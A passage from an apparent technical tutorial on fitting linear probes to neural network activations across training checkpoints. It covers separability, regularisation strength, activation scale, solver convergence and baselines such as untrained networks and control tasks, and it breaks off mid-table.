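With 500 images, an unpenalised probe on 512 activations can fit any labels, and showing this doesn't require Cover's formula. Requiring the score w·h to equal +1 for every image of one class and −1 for every image of the other gives 500 equations in 512 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are. If the 500 digits are given random labels, the probe's training accuracy will therefore be 100%, while its accuracy on new images will be about 50%. With the 4,000 fitting images, a probe on the last hidden layer can't fit random labels perfectly, but a probe on an early layer with 8,192 activations after flattening still can.

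Studies of language models are often well within the separable range. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regressions for 27 concepts, such as the difference between male and female words. Each concept had 4 to 228 word pairs, or at most 456 examples, while one of their models had 4,096 activations per input. A probe could have fitted any labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy could not have served as evidence. They instead tested whether a probe's weights pointed in the same direction as the average difference between the paired words. They computed that difference from half of the pairs, fitted the probe on the other half, and repeated the fit with shuffled labels for comparison. The real labels gave the expected alignment.

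### When an unpenalised fit exists

When the fitting data are separable, the unpenalised objective has no minimum. Suppose some w and b classify every example correctly. Doubling both leaves every predicted class the same and lowers the loss on every example. An example with a score of 1 on the correct side adds 0.31 to the total loss, one with a score of 2 adds 0.13, and one with a score of 10 adds 0.00005. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

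Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for labels that do depend on the features. (The maximum likelihood estimate is the w and b that minimise the unpenalised loss.) They assumed Gaussian features and labels drawn at random with the probabilities that a logistic regression would give. For two equally common classes, the threshold is

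h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true score across examples, which measures the strength of the signal. V is a standard normal number X multiplied by its label, which is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γX)) and −1 otherwise. Z is a standard normal number independent of V. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the probability that the estimate exists tends to 1 if d/n is below h(γ) and to 0 if it is above.

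With no signal (γ = 0), V is standard normal, so tV − Z is symmetric around zero with variance t² + 1. The mean square of its positive part is half the variance, (t² + 1)/2, which is smallest at t = 0. The threshold is therefore 1/2, which agrees with Cover's n = 2d. A stronger signal lowers the threshold, which falls to zero in the limit of a perfect signal.

Unequal classes also lower the threshold. If 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no signal, the threshold is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this in simulations with 4,000 examples, where the estimate existed in every trial when d/n was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. A probe on 512 activations that distinguishes one digit from the other nine therefore needs about 2,000 images before random labels stop being separable, compared with about 1,000 for equal classes.

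The theorem assumes that d/n is below 1, so it does not cover 500 images with 512 activations, but Cover's count already settles that case. For the 4,000 fitting images, d/n is 0.128. ReLU activations are not Gaussian, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but its dependence on signal strength matters for a series of checkpoints. An unpenalised colour probe might have a finite solution on the untrained network and none at epoch 20, once the network represents colour clearly. From then on, its weights would depend on when the solver stopped, since stopping early acts as a hidden penalty. Any λ above zero removes the problem, because the penalised objective has a single finite minimum as long as both classes occur in the fitting data.

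### How the scale of the activations changes the penalty

Suppose that at epoch 20 every activation is s times as large as it was at epoch 5, and that nothing else has changed. A probe with weights w′ on the new activations gives the score w′·(sh) + b. The weights w = sw′ give exactly the same score on the old activations. In terms of w, the penalty on the new probe is ½ Σⱼ wⱼ²/s², so its objective is

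C Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (1/(2s²)) Σⱼ wⱼ²

Multiplying this by s² gives s²C Σᵢ ℓᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wⱼ², which is the objective for the old activations with s²C in place of C. If the activations triple in size, a probe fitted with C = 1 behaves like one fitted to the old activations with C = 9. With an L1 penalty the factor is s, so C = 1 behaves like C = 3.

Changing the strength of the penalty can raise a probe's accuracy even though the activations contain exactly the same information. The penalty usually changes the direction of the weights w and bias b, taken together as one vector, as well as their size. If it only shrank w and b by the same factor, the predicted classes would not change, and neither would the accuracy.

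In an invented example, a layer has two activations. The first depends on shape and is 0.02 above its average for class 1 and 0.02 below for class 0. Image brightness also shifts both activations by the same amount, which varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.04. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness and identifies the class perfectly, but this requires large weights with opposite signs. Under a strong penalty, the probe relies mostly on the first activation, so brightness still affects its output. The table shows the accuracy from minimising the objective with λ = 1/(500C), the value for 500 images, ignoring sampling error.

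| Activations | C = 1/9 | C = 1 | C = 9 | C = 81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original size | 70% | 73% | 91% | 100% |
| Three times as large | 73% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the first row shifted one column to the left. A researcher who used only C = 1 would see shape accuracy rise from 73% to 91% and might conclude that the network had learned more about shape between the two checkpoints.

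The activations in this example are small, but the same effect can occur in a layer with large activations, along any direction in which they vary little. When the scores are near zero, the curvature of the average loss along a direction is a quarter of the variance of the activations along it. The curvature of the penalty is 1/(nC), so the penalty dominates in directions whose variance is below about 4/(nC). For 4,000 images and C = 1, this threshold is a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 0.03. Where predictions are confident, the loss is flatter, so the penalty also matters at higher variances.

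Comparisons between layers and comparisons with the untrained network have the same problem. If the untrained network's activations are smaller than the trained network's, C = 1 penalises its probe more heavily and exaggerates the gain from training.

A researcher can quickly check whether a suspicious jump in accuracy between two checkpoints could come from a change in the scale of the activations. If their typical size grew by a factor of s, the researcher refits the probe on the earlier checkpoint with C multiplied by s². If accuracy rises to the later level, the change of scale is enough to explain the jump.

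### Making checkpoints comparable

Standardising the activations removes their scale before the fit. For each activation, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, computing both from that checkpoint's fitting images and applying the same values to the validation and test images. If every activation triples, the standardised values stay the same because the division cancels the factor of three. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the solution when the penalty excludes the offset, although it can help the solver.

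Standardising has side effects, mainly because it gives every activation equal importance. Suppose a unit is zero on all but two of the 4,000 fitting images and has the same positive value on those two. Its standard deviation is about 2% of that value, so its standardised value on the two images is about 45. The probe can then memorise both images with a small weight that adds almost nothing to the penalty. Units like this are common in ReLU layers, and their number may change during training. Dropping units that are active on fewer than, say, 20 fitting images limits the problem.

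Standardising also hides differences in scale between units. If the network represents shape only by tiny differences in a few units, its output layer needs large weights to use them. After standardising, a probe can use those units as easily as any others. This is fine for testing whether shape is linearly decodable at all, but misleading for measuring how prominent shape is among the network's features.

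A milder method is to divide all the activations of a checkpoint by a single number, such as their overall root-mean-square deviation from the mean. This corrects for a uniform change of scale and keeps the relative sizes of the units. But training rarely scales every unit equally. If the colour units grow tenfold while the shape units stay the same, the divisor grows too, so the shape units shrink after division. The penalty then constrains the shape probe more strongly, and its accuracy may fall even though the shape units have not changed.

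Choosing C separately at each checkpoint removes the need to pick one feature scale for the whole series. Multiplying the features by s has the same effect as multiplying C by s², so a search over a wide enough range of C finds the same probe before and after rescaling. In the running example, the researcher could fit the shape probe with C = 0.0001, 0.001 and so on up to 10,000, and keep the value with the best accuracy on the 2,000 validation images. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range is too narrow. The untrained network needs the same search, or the comparison with it will be unfair.

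The C with the highest validation accuracy depends partly on which images are in the validation sample. Several values of C will often give accuracies within one standard error of each other, which is about 0.9 points here. A common convention is to choose the strongest penalty whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. Another option is to choose C by validation cross-entropy, which varies more smoothly with C than accuracy does because it responds to small changes in the predicted probabilities.

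The accuracy for every C at every checkpoint is worth reporting, even when C is well chosen. For six checkpoints and nine values of C, this gives a table of 54 accuracies per feature, with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each C. If shape accuracy rises between epoch 5 and epoch 20 in every column, the penalty cannot explain the rise. If the two rows contain the same accuracies at different values of C, as in the two-activation example, the change is probably due to the scale of the activations. For the running example, a sensible default is to standardise the activations and then search over C. Repeating the search on the raw activations at one or two checkpoints shows whether standardising matters.

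### How much the penalty matters in practice

The penalty matters even for linear probes, which many researchers had chosen because they seemed too simple to overfit. Immer and colleagues fitted linear probes to the language model BERT to predict the part of speech of German words. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. As they weakened the penalty, the gap between training and test cross-entropy widened. The wider gap does not show how much accuracy suffered, because cross-entropy also rises when a probe makes the same mistakes with more confidence.

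In a further experiment on English, Immer and colleagues gave every weight its own penalty and chose the strengths by a Bayesian criterion. It measures how probable the observed labels are when averaged over all the weights that the prior allows, so it gives a lower score to a probe that could have fitted many other labellings as well. For every kind of word representation they tried, the best probe had a group of weights that the penalty pushed to practically zero, which suggests that even a linear probe on BERT had more weights than the task needed.

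A 2026 experiment found a similar benefit from stronger penalties, though a modest one. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied ten language models repairing faults in an emulated computer network, one command at a time. Their probes read a model's activations and predicted whether the network would get closer to full repair ("progress") or further from it ("harm"). They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. They then refitted everything with seven values of C between 0.05 and 4. Adding the margins they report to their baseline's scores gives these results for probes on the last layer:

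| Prediction | C = 0.05 | C = 0.5 | C = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress within three commands | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.817 |
| Progress by the end of the attempt | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
| Harm within three commands | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Harm by the end of the attempt | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.704 |

An 80-fold change in C moved these scores by only one or two hundredths, but that was large compared with the activation probe's lead over the baseline. The baseline was a logistic regression on information available without looking inside the model, such as the text of the command and the model's confidence. For harm within three commands, the probe beat it by 0.014 at C = 4 and by 0.043 at C = 0.05. The methods ranked in the same order at every C, which supports the conclusion that activations add information, but how much they add depends on the penalty. The probes did best at the strongest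 penalty tested, so an even stronger one might have done better.

No single value of C was best for both methods. For harm by the end of the attempt, the baseline improved from 0.638 to 0.660 as the penalty weakened, while the probe got worse. Labarta and colleagues say the baseline changed by less than 0.01 on every target, but their figures for this target show a change of 0.022. A checkpoint series could have the same problem if the untrained and trained networks do best with different values of C.

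Large differences, like those in Park and colleagues' texture experiments, will probably remain under any reasonable choice of C, but a rise of two or three points between neighbouring checkpoints could much more easily disappear.

A probe's weights can be far more sensitive to C than its accuracy is. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fitted logistic regressions to the activations of the language model Gemma 2 while it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Training accuracy was between 0.980 and 1.000 for all four values of C they used, which were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and infinity (no penalty). A sparse autoencoder had extracted 16,384 features from the same activations, and they listed the 30 features that received the largest weights from each probe. They measured each list's agreement with the unpenalised probe's list by the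 Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| C | Jaccard index with the unpenalised probe | Features in common, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

The probe with C = 0.01 and the unpenalised probe fitted the training labels about equally well, but their top features were almost entirely different. As Cover's count shows, training accuracy is a poor guide when there are thousands of activations, so these figures don't show whether the four probes would also have agreed on new statements. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the probe relies on" had no clear meaning without an arbitrary choice of C. For their main analysis, they used a different probe that has no penalty to set.

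In checkpoint probing, this affects any conclusion drawn from w itself. A researcher might compute the angle between the shape directions at epochs 20 and 50 to see whether the network reorganised its representation. If the activations grew between those epochs, the effective penalty also changed, which could change the angle. The results of experiments that remove or edit the direction w in the network also depend on C. Repeating the comparison at several values of C, and on two random halves of the fitting images from the same checkpoint, shows how large an angle can arise without any change in the network.

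### Finding a few relevant units with L1

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so it can reduce a probe to a handful of units. A weight stays at zero as long as changing it slightly would lower the average loss at a rate below λ. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero and the probe gives the same output for every input. As the researcher lowers λ, units enter the probe. With two equally common classes and standardised activations, the first is the unit whose average activation differs most between the classes. Later units enter if they help to correct the remaining errors. Plotting accuracy against the number of non-zero weights shows how many units the probe needs to reach a given accuracy.

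Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, applied this to a network much like the one in the running example, with 32 units in its last hidden layer and ρ = 0.9. After training, they froze the network and refitted the last layer twice with an L1 penalty, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. The refitted layers used only four of the 32 units, three for the digit class and one for the colour.

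Li and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that networks form separate subnetworks for the intended feature and the shortcut. The result fits that hypothesis, but an L1 penalty would produce short lists of units in many other networks too. If ten units carried nearly the same information about colour, the penalty would tend to keep one or two and drop the rest. A unit with zero weight may therefore still be a good predictor by itself, but it adds too little to the units already chosen.

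Two further fits would test the separation more directly. The first removes the selected colour unit and refits the colour probe on the other 31. If accuracy stays high, other units also carry colour. The second fits a colour probe on the three digit units alone. If its accuracy is high, those units carry colour as well as shape, and the two sets are less separate than the L1 weights suggest.

The selection also depends on scale, since a unit with large activations needs only a small weight and so is penalised less. Standardising the activations first removes this dependence. It also helps scikit-learn's saga solver, which is guaranteed to converge quickly only when features have similar scales. Refitting on several random subsets of the images then shows which units the penalty selects every time and which it selects only by chance. Once the list is stable, an ordinary L2 probe on just those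 units gives a better estimate of their accuracy, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps.

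## Running the fit to convergence

For a given C, the objective has a single minimum, and the probe should use the weights at that minimum. If the solver, the algorithm that searches for those weights, stops too soon, the probe's accuracy depends on where the search started and how long it ran, as well as on the network.

### How L-BFGS finds the minimum

The penalised objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so moving downhill leads to the minimum from any starting point. The solver finds its way by the gradient, which lists the slope of the objective along each weight. For weight j, the slope is

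gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(hᵢ) − zᵢ) hᵢⱼ + λwⱼ

and all these slopes are zero only at the minimum. Gradient descent, the simplest solver, repeatedly subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Newton's method takes better steps by also using the curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. But for a layer with 8,192 activations, the curvature is a table of 67 million numbers.

L-BFGS estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over its recent steps. Suppose there is one weight, and the slope is −0.5 at w = 0 and −0.3 at w = 1. The slope rose by 0.2 over one unit, so at that rate it will reach zero after another 1.5 units, and the next step goes to w = 2.5. With many weights, L-BFGS makes the same kind of estimate along the directions of its last few steps, and it shortens any step that does not lower the objective enough. Scikit-learn calls the L-BFGS routine in the Python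 library SciPy, which stores the last ten steps by default.

The search ends when the largest slope, ignoring signs, is at or below a set tolerance, when an iteration barely lowers the objective, or when the number of iterations reaches a cap. By default, scikit-learn uses L-BFGS with a tolerance of 0.0001 and a cap of 100 iterations. A convergence warning usually means that the solver reached the cap first and returned its current weights. The probe may still be accurate, but more iterations could change it.

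The solver can stop too early without giving a warning, because the slopes it checks depend on the size of the activations. In a layer where every activation is tiny, the most informative unit might be 0.0001 above its average for class 1 and 0.0001 below it for class 0. With all weights at zero and equal classes, the slope for this unit is −0.00005. That is within the default tolerance, so the solver stops after zero iterations and gives no warning. The probe then assigns every image a probability of one half, even if the unit separates the classes perfectly. Standardising the activations prevents this.

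### Separable data without a penalty

If the data are separable and there is no penalty, no minimum exists for the solver to reach. The simplest case is a single activation that is +1 for every image of class 1 and −1 for every image of class 0. Without an offset, the loss is log(1 + exp(−w)), and gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds 1/(1 + exp(w)) to the weight at each step. Once w is large, this is about exp(−w). If w = log t after t steps, the next step adds about 1/t, which is also the difference between log t and log(t + 1). The weight therefore keeps growing like log t:

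| Steps | Weight | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The slope is nearly equal to the loss, so the solver can stop once the weight passes 9.2 with a tolerance of 0.0001, or 13.8 with a tolerance of 0.000001. Both fits would end without a warning, although neither is near a minimum. A very weak penalty causes a similar problem. With C = 10,000 and 4,000 images, there is a minimum at a weight of about 14.8, but the solver can still stop at 9.2 with the default tolerance.

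With one activation, the size of the weight does not affect accuracy. With several, the direction of w can still be changing when the loss is almost zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data eventually behaves as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The boundary defined by ŵ is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Gradient descent turns towards it because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in the fit, almost all of the pull comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

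The probe's direction converges extremely slowly. For almost all datasets, the error in direction after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. A researcher who watches only the training loss would stop long before then.

Validation loss can mislead in the opposite way, rising while accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues trained a whole convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The same happens to an unpenalised probe on separable data, so stopping when the validation loss starts to rise can reduce accuracy.

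The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, is often used to train probes in deep-learning software. In a small example with two inputs, one on a much larger scale than the other, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. Two researchers could therefore fit unpenalised probes to the same activations with different optimisers, both reach 100% training accuracy, and get different accuracies on new images. With a penalty, both optimisers reach the same minimum if they run for long enough.

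### Why a fixed cap hides some features

Even when a minimum exists, gradient descent approaches it at very different speeds along different directions. Each step covers a share of the remaining distance proportional to the curvature, which is proportional to the variance of the activations when the scores are near zero. If a step covers 1% of the remaining distance along one direction, the solver gets halfway in 69 steps. Along a direction with 1/10,000 of the variance, a step covers a millionth of the remaining distance, and getting halfway takes about 693,000 steps. A larger step size would help, but too large a step overshoots the minimum along the direction with the highest variance.

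A version of the earlier two-activation example shows the effect on accuracy. As before, the first activation depends on shape and brightness shifts both activations equally, but brightness now has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the second activation from the first still identifies the class perfectly. The rows of the table differ in how far shape moves the first activation, and could represent three checkpoints of one network. The accuracies are for gradient descent with a step size of 2, zero starting weights, no penalty and no sampling error.

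| Effect of shape on the first activation | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.002 | 50% | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| ±0.02 | 54% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| ±0.2 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shape was perfectly decodable at all three checkpoints, and only the strength of the signal grew. With a cap of 100 steps, however, measured shape accuracy rises from 54% to 84% and then to 100%, which could be mistaken for the network gradually learning shape. In the middle row, the difference between the activations has about 1/10,000 of the variance of their sum. Accuracy recovers much sooner than the weights settle, because it depends only on the weights' direction.

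The cap acts as a penalty, an effect called implicit regularisation. For directions with low variance, stopping gradient descent after t steps of size η gives roughly the same weights as a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). With a step size of 2, stopping after 100 steps is like using λ = 0.005, which for 4,000 images means C = 0.05. If the intended feature varies less than the shortcut, as complex features often do, the cap will delay its apparent onset more than the shortcut's.

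L-BFGS reduces the problem because its curvature estimates allow longer steps along low-variance directions. It needs only a few iterations with two activations, but with 512 activations and a memory of ten steps, the estimates are much rougher and 100 iterations may not be enough.

Standardising helps when the informative units have smaller activations than the others, but not in the example above, where both activations already have a standard deviation of about 1 and the informative direction is the small difference between them. Whitening, which Holstege and colleagues tested against shortcuts, would give that difference the same variance as the sum. Running more iterations would also solve the problem, without changing what the penalty favours.

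### Results that changed after better fitting

Poorly fitted probes can create large differences between networks. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) re-examined Dani and Liebe's claim that briefly training a network further on unlabelled recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) made seizures much easier for a probe to detect. The reported gain for the BIOT network was 36.2 points of AUROC on a 0–100 scale. By default, the released code applied the extra training to a network with random weights. When Johny and Sankoorikal started from the pretrained weights, the gain on the original data split disappeared.

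Smaller gains remained in other settings, and most of these came from how the probes were trained. The standard recipe trained each probe for ten epochs at one learning rate. On BIOT's features, the last epoch was the best in 58 of 90 fits, so many probes were probably still improving when training stopped. On a second set of recordings, the network's extra training seemed to add 9.2 points under this recipe. The gain on the same features fell to 1.7 points after a search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 epochs each. For two versions of the network with more extra training, the search reduced the apparent gains from 21.1 and 21.5 points to 2.4 and 3.1.

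The short recipe also distorted the comparison between the pretrained network and one with random weights, because their features differed in scale:

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | BIOT with random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten epochs, raw features | 55.0 | 90.1 |
| Ten epochs, standardised features | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Logistic regression, standardised features | 84.0 | 89.1 |

All three rows use the original data split, which has only two test patients, so the random network's lead is weak evidence about pretraining in general. But the gap fell from 35 points to 5 without any change to either network. In the recordings that Johny and Sankoorikal measured, the random features were 3.5 to 11 times as large as the pretrained ones, so they were probably faster to fit at a fixed learning rate.

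The longer search still used early stopping, so it did not guarantee convergence. In two settings, Johny and Sankoorikal therefore refitted the BIOT probes as logistic regressions with L-BFGS, a tolerance of 0.000001 and a cap of 20,000 iterations. They counted a fit as converged if it stopped before the cap, without a warning, and with no slope larger than 0.00001. All 840 fits met these criteria. They then refitted the 120 probes with the best values of C, using a tolerance a thousand times smaller, and every validation AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points.

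With converged probes, none of the eight comparisons showed a gain from the extra training. In five, the results supported a difference of less than 3 points in either direction. The other three were inconclusive, and the widest interval included a gain of 10.8 points. Running the fit to convergence ruled out the solver as an explanation for these results, but it could not reduce the uncertainty from having few patients.

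Poor convergence does not always change the conclusion. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of pretraining networks on intensive-care records, originally using probes trained for at most 50 epochs. The probes were scored by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and suits rare outcomes. Refitting them as converged logistic regressions raised AUPRC in 132 of 135 runs, by 0.017 on average, but did not change the order of the three methods in any of the nine combinations of dataset and outcome.

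The improvement was largest for predicting death within the next day, where a validation score based on few deaths had stopped 82% of the original probes early. In one database, running the probes to convergence reduced the best method's lead over the next best from 0.058 to 0.035. For the other outcomes, over 90% of the probes had reached the cap, yet convergence added only 0.004 to 0.012 to each method's score. A fit that reaches the cap therefore needs checking, but its score may be close to the converged one.

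### Early stopping as a deliberate choice

An unconverged probe sometimes works better on new kinds of data. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to a language model's activations using the LIBLINEAR solver, with iteration caps of 1,000, 50, 16, 8 and 4. They tested each probe on a subject area left out of the fitting data. The fits with caps of 1,000 and 16 converged and performed equally well. The fits with caps of 8 and 4 did not converge, but the cap of 8 gave the highest AUROC. Rose and colleagues suggest that the low cap acted as early stopping.

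That explanation is plausible, but a stronger penalty might have had the same effect. They tried values of C from 15 to 35, which all give a much weaker penalty than scikit-learn's default of 1. The best iteration cap may also not carry over to other studies, since LIBLINEAR and L-BFGS do different amounts of work in each iteration.

Early stopping is a legitimate form of regularisation if the researcher chooses the number of steps on validation data and reports it. The starting weights, the solver and its step size then become part of the probe's definition, because changing any of them changes the result. If the solver instead stops by accident at the default iteration cap, the amount of regularisation depends on the scale and correlations of the activations. These change during training, so the effect may be strong at epoch 1 and negligible at epoch 50. For a checkpoint series, it is simpler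 to run every fit to convergence and control the regularisation through C alone.

### Checks for a checkpoint series

- **Iterations and gradient.** The researcher should log the number of iterations, which scikit-learn stores as `n_iter_`, and calculate the largest slope from the formula above. The formula uses the average loss. With the summed loss and 4,000 images, every slope is 4,000 times as large, so a converged fit can seem to fail the same threshold.
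- **A longer fit.** Refitting a few probes with ten times the cap and a tolerance a hundred times smaller shows whether the accuracies are stable. Raising the cap alone changes nothing if the tolerance ended the fit.
- **One rule for all checkpoints.** The untrained network and every later checkpoint need the same solver, tolerance and cap. If one checkpoint needs 5,000 iterations, the others can have the same cap at no extra cost, since their fits will stop when they reach the tolerance.
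- **Warm starts.** A warm start begins a fit from the weights of an earlier one. scikit-learn's *Regularization path of L1- Logistic Regression* uses warm starts to move through a series of penalties, with a low tolerance so that each fit converges. Between checkpoints they are riskier. If the epoch-20 probe starts from the epoch-5 weights and stops too soon, its accuracy partly reflects the earlier probe. Starting every checkpoint from zero weights avoids this.

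## Baselines that show what training added

Suppose the shape probe at epoch 200 has converged and classifies 82% of the balanced test images correctly. That accuracy could have several explanations. Beating one of the baselines below by a clear margin rules out the explanation listed beside it.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Always giving the most frequent answer | The probe makes no use of the activations |
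| Same probe, shuffled labels | The evaluation has a flaw, such as test images in the fitting set |
| Same probe on the raw pixels | Shape was just as easy to read from the image |
| Same probe on the untrained network | The architecture makes shape readable without training |
| Control task | The probe can learn almost any grouping of the digits |
| Same network trained on another feature | Any training on these images would have had this effect |

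A network trained on shape alone then shows how high the accuracy could have been.

### Guessing, shuffled labels and raw inputs

Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy, but the baseline is higher when the classes are unequal. For example, a probe that picks out one digit among ten equally common ones gets 90% by always answering "no". A simple property of the input can raise the baseline further. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed networks for part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, and compared the probes with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the fitting data. This rule uses no network and was right 89.9% of the time.

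For the shuffled-label baseline, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the images and refits the probe. Accuracy on new images should fall to the level of guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a check for networks trained on a bracket-matching task, where guessing from a symbol's position gives 24.2% accuracy. Probes reached 100% on the real labels and between 24.1% and 24.4% on shuffled ones.

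Shuffling also breaks links that the researcher may want to keep. In the correlated test set described earlier, 95% of the red images belong to class 1, and a colour-only probe scores 95%. Compared with the 50% from fully shuffled labels, this score seems to show that the probe uses shape. If the researcher shuffles labels only among images of the same colour, 95% of the red images still have label 1. A probe fitted to these labels also scores 95%, so the comparison no longer suggests that the original probe uses shape. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether transplanting a language model's hidden state will succeed. Transplants of states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes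 scored higher than the control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

The raw-input baseline is a probe fitted to the pixels. If it also reaches 82%, the network's layers have not made shape easier for a probe to detect. In some fields, researchers can use standard measurements instead of raw inputs. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) fitted linear probes to a network that assembles molecules step by step. The probe explained 58.6% of the variation in drug-likeness between molecules, while a linear fit to ordinary chemical descriptors explained 61.2%.

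The same network with random weights gave 58.1%, so training added half a percentage point. On all eleven properties, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one or beat it. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes could not detect what it had learned. A S and colleagues used a single random initialisation, so the exact size of such small gains is uncertain.

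### Why untrained networks do well

A layer with random weights mixes its inputs but usually discards little information. If the layer computes at least as many weighted sums as it has inputs, a linear readout can almost always recover the inputs. With fewer sums, the distances between images stay roughly the same, so well-separated classes tend to remain separated.

The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but other units can supply what it removes. For any weighted sum u,

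u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u)

so two units with opposite weights preserve u completely. A wide random layer contains many units that point in roughly opposite directions, and a probe can combine them to similar effect.

Random units can even make a feature easier to decode than it was in the input. The exclusive-or of two binary features a and c defeated the linear probe in the earlier example. After a ReLU layer, the sum

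max(0, a − c) + max(0, c − a)

equals 1 when a and c differ and 0 when they agree. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two units, but a probe can build the same function from enough other units. This helps explain why untrained layers lowered the probe error in Alain and Bengio's MNIST experiment.

Stacking random layers loses some information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested whether a small language model represents the locations of places. Probes on the word vectors that enter the model explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After the vectors passed through all the layers with random weights, probes explained about 38%. With trained layers, the figure was slightly higher than for the input vectors. At the last layer, the input was therefore a stricter baseline than the untrained network.

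Zhang and Bowman found that the untrained baseline depends heavily on how much data the probe is trained on. They compared an untrained LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, with LSTM language models trained on 63 million sentences. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for probes on the first layer.

| Share of probe data used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained network | Trained network |
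| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

Training seems to add 3 points when the probe is fitted on all the data, but it adds 20 when the probe is fitted on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with many examples can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one. In the running example, it is therefore worth fitting the shape probe on 100 and 400 images as well as all 4,000, for both the trained and the untrained network.

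A probe that clearly beats guessing may not do detectably better on a trained network than on untrained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, because the word vectors already provide much of it, but the comparison gives no evidence that training made it easier for a probe to read from those layers.

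### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

An untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network's architecture. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied how much comes from the probe itself. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the word's context.

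For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same tag frequencies as in real text. Each word then kept its random tag wherever it appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, every "dog" in the fitting and test data counted as a verb. A probe can do well on new sentences only by identifying each word and remembering its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

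selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task gives every occurrence of a word the same arbitrary label, so a probe can learn the labels in training and apply them when the same words recur in the test set. Accuracy on this task therefore measures how well a probe can learn an arbitrary rule about its inputs. With ordinary label shuffling, two occurrences of "dog" could get different labels, and no probe could predict the labels of new examples.

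| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
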